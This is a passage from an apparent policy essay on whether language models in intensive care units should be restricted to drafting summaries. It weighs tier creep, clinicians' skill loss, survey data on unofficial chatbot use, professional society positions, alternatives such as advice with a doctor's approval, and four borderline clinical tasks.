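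Another objection is that human review can lower accuracy, as it did with CORA's answers. If a model decides better alone than with a doctor, always requiring a doctor will keep some patients from getting the best treatment. The evidence that models do better alone comes from questions with known answers, mostly outside intensive care. It justifies a trial comparing the model alone with the model and doctor together, but not yet removing the doctor from routine care.

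### When a draft becomes advice

A summary can influence a doctor's judgment even if it contains no recommendation. Drudi and colleagues give a sample summary of an ICU patient's last six hours. His norepinephrine dose is stable, but his lactate has risen from 2.1 to 4.5 mmol/L, he is passing little urine, a nurse has noted mottled limbs, and the ventilator needs 25% more pressure to deliver a breath. The summary includes no diagnosis, but any intensivist who reads it will suspect a new problem with his circulation. If it left out the lactate and the mottling, the stable norepinephrine dose would suggest that he was doing well.

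A model's draft selects what the doctor sees, so nobody should treat drafting as harmless. She needs a summary of some kind, though, and a colleague's summary is also selective. But she can question a colleague who has examined the patient. To get the same protection with a model's draft, she would have to check the source for the few facts that could change treatment, such as drug doses, allergies and the latest lactate.

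A drafted plan is harder to defend. If the model writes "add vasopressin if the norepinephrine dose rises further" under the heading "Plan", it has given advice, even if the hospital calls the document a draft. A rule that limits the model to drafting therefore has to restrict what the draft contains. The model may restate a decision that a clinician has already recorded, with its time and source, but it has to leave new decisions blank.

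Even that boundary is easy to cross in a chat. Devanand and colleagues call this "tier creep". A doctor might ask for a summary of the night, then ask what could explain the rising lactate, and then ask what to do about it, moving from drafting to treatment advice without deciding to. They propose that clinicians periodically stop and check whether they are still doing the task they started. A busy doctor may forget, so a drafting tool without an open chat would be safer.

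### Skill loss

Doctors who rely on a model may also lose the ability to work without it. Drudi and colleagues imagine an AI system that always detects when a patient's breathing and the ventilator are out of sync. Future intensivists might then never learn to spot the problem by watching the patient and the screen. Of the physicians Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 82.0% were concerned that generative AI would erode clinical judgement. A year earlier, 76.8% of a different group had the same concern, but the difference could be due to chance.

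No study appears to have measured whether ICU staff lose skills through using language models. Réa-Neto and Vieira cite reviews warning that relying on AI chat systems can harm the development of thinking skills, but they note that some of the research they draw on took place in laboratories or classrooms.

Limiting models to drafting would reduce this risk without removing it. A resident who writes the man's discharge summary has to put nine days in order and explain why each treatment started and stopped, which is partly how she learns to understand a case. If a model writes it for her, she gets less practice. Drudi and colleagues, by contrast, expect that handing over routine notes will free doctors' attention for difficult judgements. Both effects are plausible, and senior doctors may gain time while trainees lose practice.

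Réa-Neto and Vieira propose that trainees write down a leading diagnosis, the alternatives, the mechanism and a plan before consulting the model, and then justify any change. They say this also needs testing. A hospital could test it by having residents write some summaries unaided, before the model is introduced and at intervals afterwards, and comparing what they leave out.

### What staff already do

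A restriction also has to work in units where staff already use chatbots on their own initiative. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 456 academic intensive care physicians in December 2024 and 372 in December 2025. The share who used generative AI rose from 64.7% to 94.1%, while the share with any training in it stayed at about 13%. In the later survey, 34.0% of users used it daily.

The true share is probably lower, because the team recruited through WeChat groups and academic conferences, which attract physicians who are active online. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Only 25.5% of the later group said they had used generative AI before January 2025, but 64.7% of the earlier group reported using it in December 2024. Either the two groups differed or many physicians misremembered when they had started.

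Other surveys found less use. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 22 of 57 acute care clinicians (39%), most of whom worked in ICUs, had used AI in clinical practice. The question covered AI in general, not only chatbots.

Clinicians already use these tools for more than drafting. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a survey of 1,005 British family doctors in January 2025, of whom 25% used generative AI. Among those users, 35% used it to write documents after appointments, 27% to suggest diagnoses and 24% to suggest treatment options. Only 3% said their employer had prohibited it. In a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic, however, hospital doctors at first used a model for clinical reasoning and administration, and later more for documentation, summaries and research (Souaid, Ryu and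 colleagues, 2026, *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*). But only 20 people answered the first survey and 17 the second, and those who had lost interest may not have replied.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow AI" for medical professionals' use of unauthorised tools. It points out that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT have not had the assessment that EU law requires of AI tools for clinical purposes. If a hospital bans advice from language models and provides no alternative, some doctors will use these tools on their phones, where the hospital can't see the question, the answer or what happened next.

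This is a good reason to offer an approved drafting tool that protects patients' data and logs requests. Some would go further and argue that hospitals should provide a good source of advice, since doctors will seek it anyway. Such a source would probably be safer than an unknown chatbot. The popularity of advice makes trials of it more urgent, but it is not evidence that the advice helps patients.

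### Whether a restriction would block the trials

A rule against routine use could prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. Cecconi and colleagues warn against postponing innovation indefinitely and prefer continuous monitoring after release to "rigid pre-market restrictions". But they also call for rigorous evaluation of safety and efficacy before AI products enter clinical use. These positions are compatible only if the evaluation is proportionate to the risk, with far more for a pump controller than for a tool that formats notes.

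The rule explicitly allows research, so it doesn't forbid the necessary trials. Patients can likewise receive new drugs in trials long before doctors can prescribe them routinely. But companies pay for drug trials because approval may follow. If a hospital or regulator never says what would end the restriction on language models, few companies will pay for a trial with thousands of patients. The rule therefore needs a stated standard of evidence for each task and a review date.

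### Where the profession stands

Professional societies have so far said little about language models in particular. The *Position Statement on Medical AI* (2025) from the UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine recognises that AI may help to predict deterioration, report on scans and make record systems more efficient. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine devoted a podcast episode, *Large language models in the ICU*, to the subject in June 2026, but neither that society nor the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine appears to have published a formal position on language models as of early October 2026. Cecconi and colleagues had asked both to write guidelines on AI that cover validation, accountability and how clinicians should work with it.

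In an international survey published by ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology and intensive care, more than 90% of clinicians were willing to use AI applications, though they also worried about overreliance, unexplained outputs and legal uncertainty. "AI applications" could mean anything from a scribe to a ventilator controller, so the survey doesn't help much in deciding whether to limit language models to drafting.

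Drudi and colleagues would go well beyond drafting, to systems that monitor patients for deterioration, forecast how a patient would respond to a treatment and identify subgroups of patients. Cecconi and colleagues favour AI for documentation and transfers of care, and suggest starting with tools that improve clinicians' performance, such as a dashboard that condenses the patient's data. Their paper is based on discussion among chosen experts, without formal voting or grading of evidence.

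Neither group argues that a model should now run an ICU patient's treatment by itself, and they disagree mostly about its role in giving advice. Drudi and colleagues blame the idea of AI as an autonomous decision-maker for slowing AI adoption, and call for prospective trials of the tools they favour.

### Three alternatives

| Alternative | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with a doctor's approval | Diagnoses or risks that nobody had considered | Doctors may follow wrong advice, and approval may come too late in an emergency |
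| Autonomy for one tightly bounded task | Less work on frequent small adjustments | A simpler controller may do the task as well |
| Autonomy only when no clinician is available in time | Treatment where there would otherwise be none | Nobody is there to catch an error |

Advice with approval is the strongest alternative to limiting models to drafting, especially for slow and puzzling problems. If the man had an unexplained fever on his eighth day, the team would have hours to consider a model's suggestions and reject bad ones. Réa-Neto and Vieira cite a study suggesting that physicians made better diagnoses in critical illness when they used a model as an extra tool. But that study, like the randomised trials of GPT-4 in other settings, used written cases or simulations. If ICU trials show that advice helps with slow decisions and that doctors reject most of the bad advice, this use should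 be the first allowed outside research.

Limiting deployment to drafting would still allow a model to act autonomously on one bounded task, such as lowering norepinephrine in small steps, as long as this starts in governed research. It is hard to find a task that is narrow enough to test but still needs a model that reads text.

When no clinician is available, it is fair to compare a model acting alone with delay rather than with expert care. The model could make more mistakes than a doctor and still do less harm than waiting. In the earlier vasopressor example, which uses invented figures, a model acting alone would injure 57 of 1,000 patients, so it would be the better choice only if waiting injured more than 57.

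Delay is rarely the only alternative to an autonomous decision in an ICU, because nurses are present even when the doctor is not. A doctor can set limits for the nurse in advance or give instructions by video from another hospital. Allowing autonomous decisions whenever no clinician is available is also open to abuse, because a hospital that cut its night staffing would create more of those moments. An exception for emergencies would have to depend on events the hospital didn't choose, such as a disaster that overwhelms the unit, and researchers would have to test the system beforehand.

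### Four borderline tasks

The restriction allows a handover summary in which the model reports what happened and a doctor completes the rest. For the man with septic shock, the model could list the night's blood pressures, fluids and drug doses. The doctor would confirm the penicillin allergy and current infusion rates at their source, and write what the day team should do if his blood pressure falls. The allergy needs particular care because the day team could give an antibiotic within the hour.

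Whether a drafted order belongs in research depends on who chose the treatment. If the doctor dictates the drug, dose and route, the model only transcribes them into the order form. It could still get a drug's name wrong, so she has to check the order before it takes effect. If the model chooses vasopressin or works out the dose, the order is a treatment recommendation and belongs in research, even though nothing happens until she approves it.

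A ranked list of possible diagnoses falls outside routine use because ranking is itself a clinical judgement. The restriction may do the most harm here, because when the man becomes breathless again, a list might alert the team to a possible clot in the lung that nobody had considered. Réa-Neto and Vieira illustrate careful use of such a list with an invented patient whose oxygen level drops on her tenth day on a ventilator. The team already suspects a clot. The model adds air or tumour fragments in the lung's blood vessels, but the team finds reasons to think both unlikely and keeps its original plan. The team also doesn't count the model's agreement about the clot as a second opinion, because the model had the same information and assumptions. The example shows sensible use, but the list didn't change the patient's treatment. Until trials show that such lists help more often than they mislead,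 a hospital could give its doctors a fixed checklist of dangerous causes of breathlessness, which doesn't depend on how a model interprets the record.

Changing ventilator settings is the clearest of the four cases. Devanand and colleagues put these settings in Tier 3, and a language model that changed them would be acting directly on the patient. The model may report the current settings and oxygen levels in a draft. If the man's breaths are too large for his height, an alarm based on a fixed rule can alert the staff without a language model.
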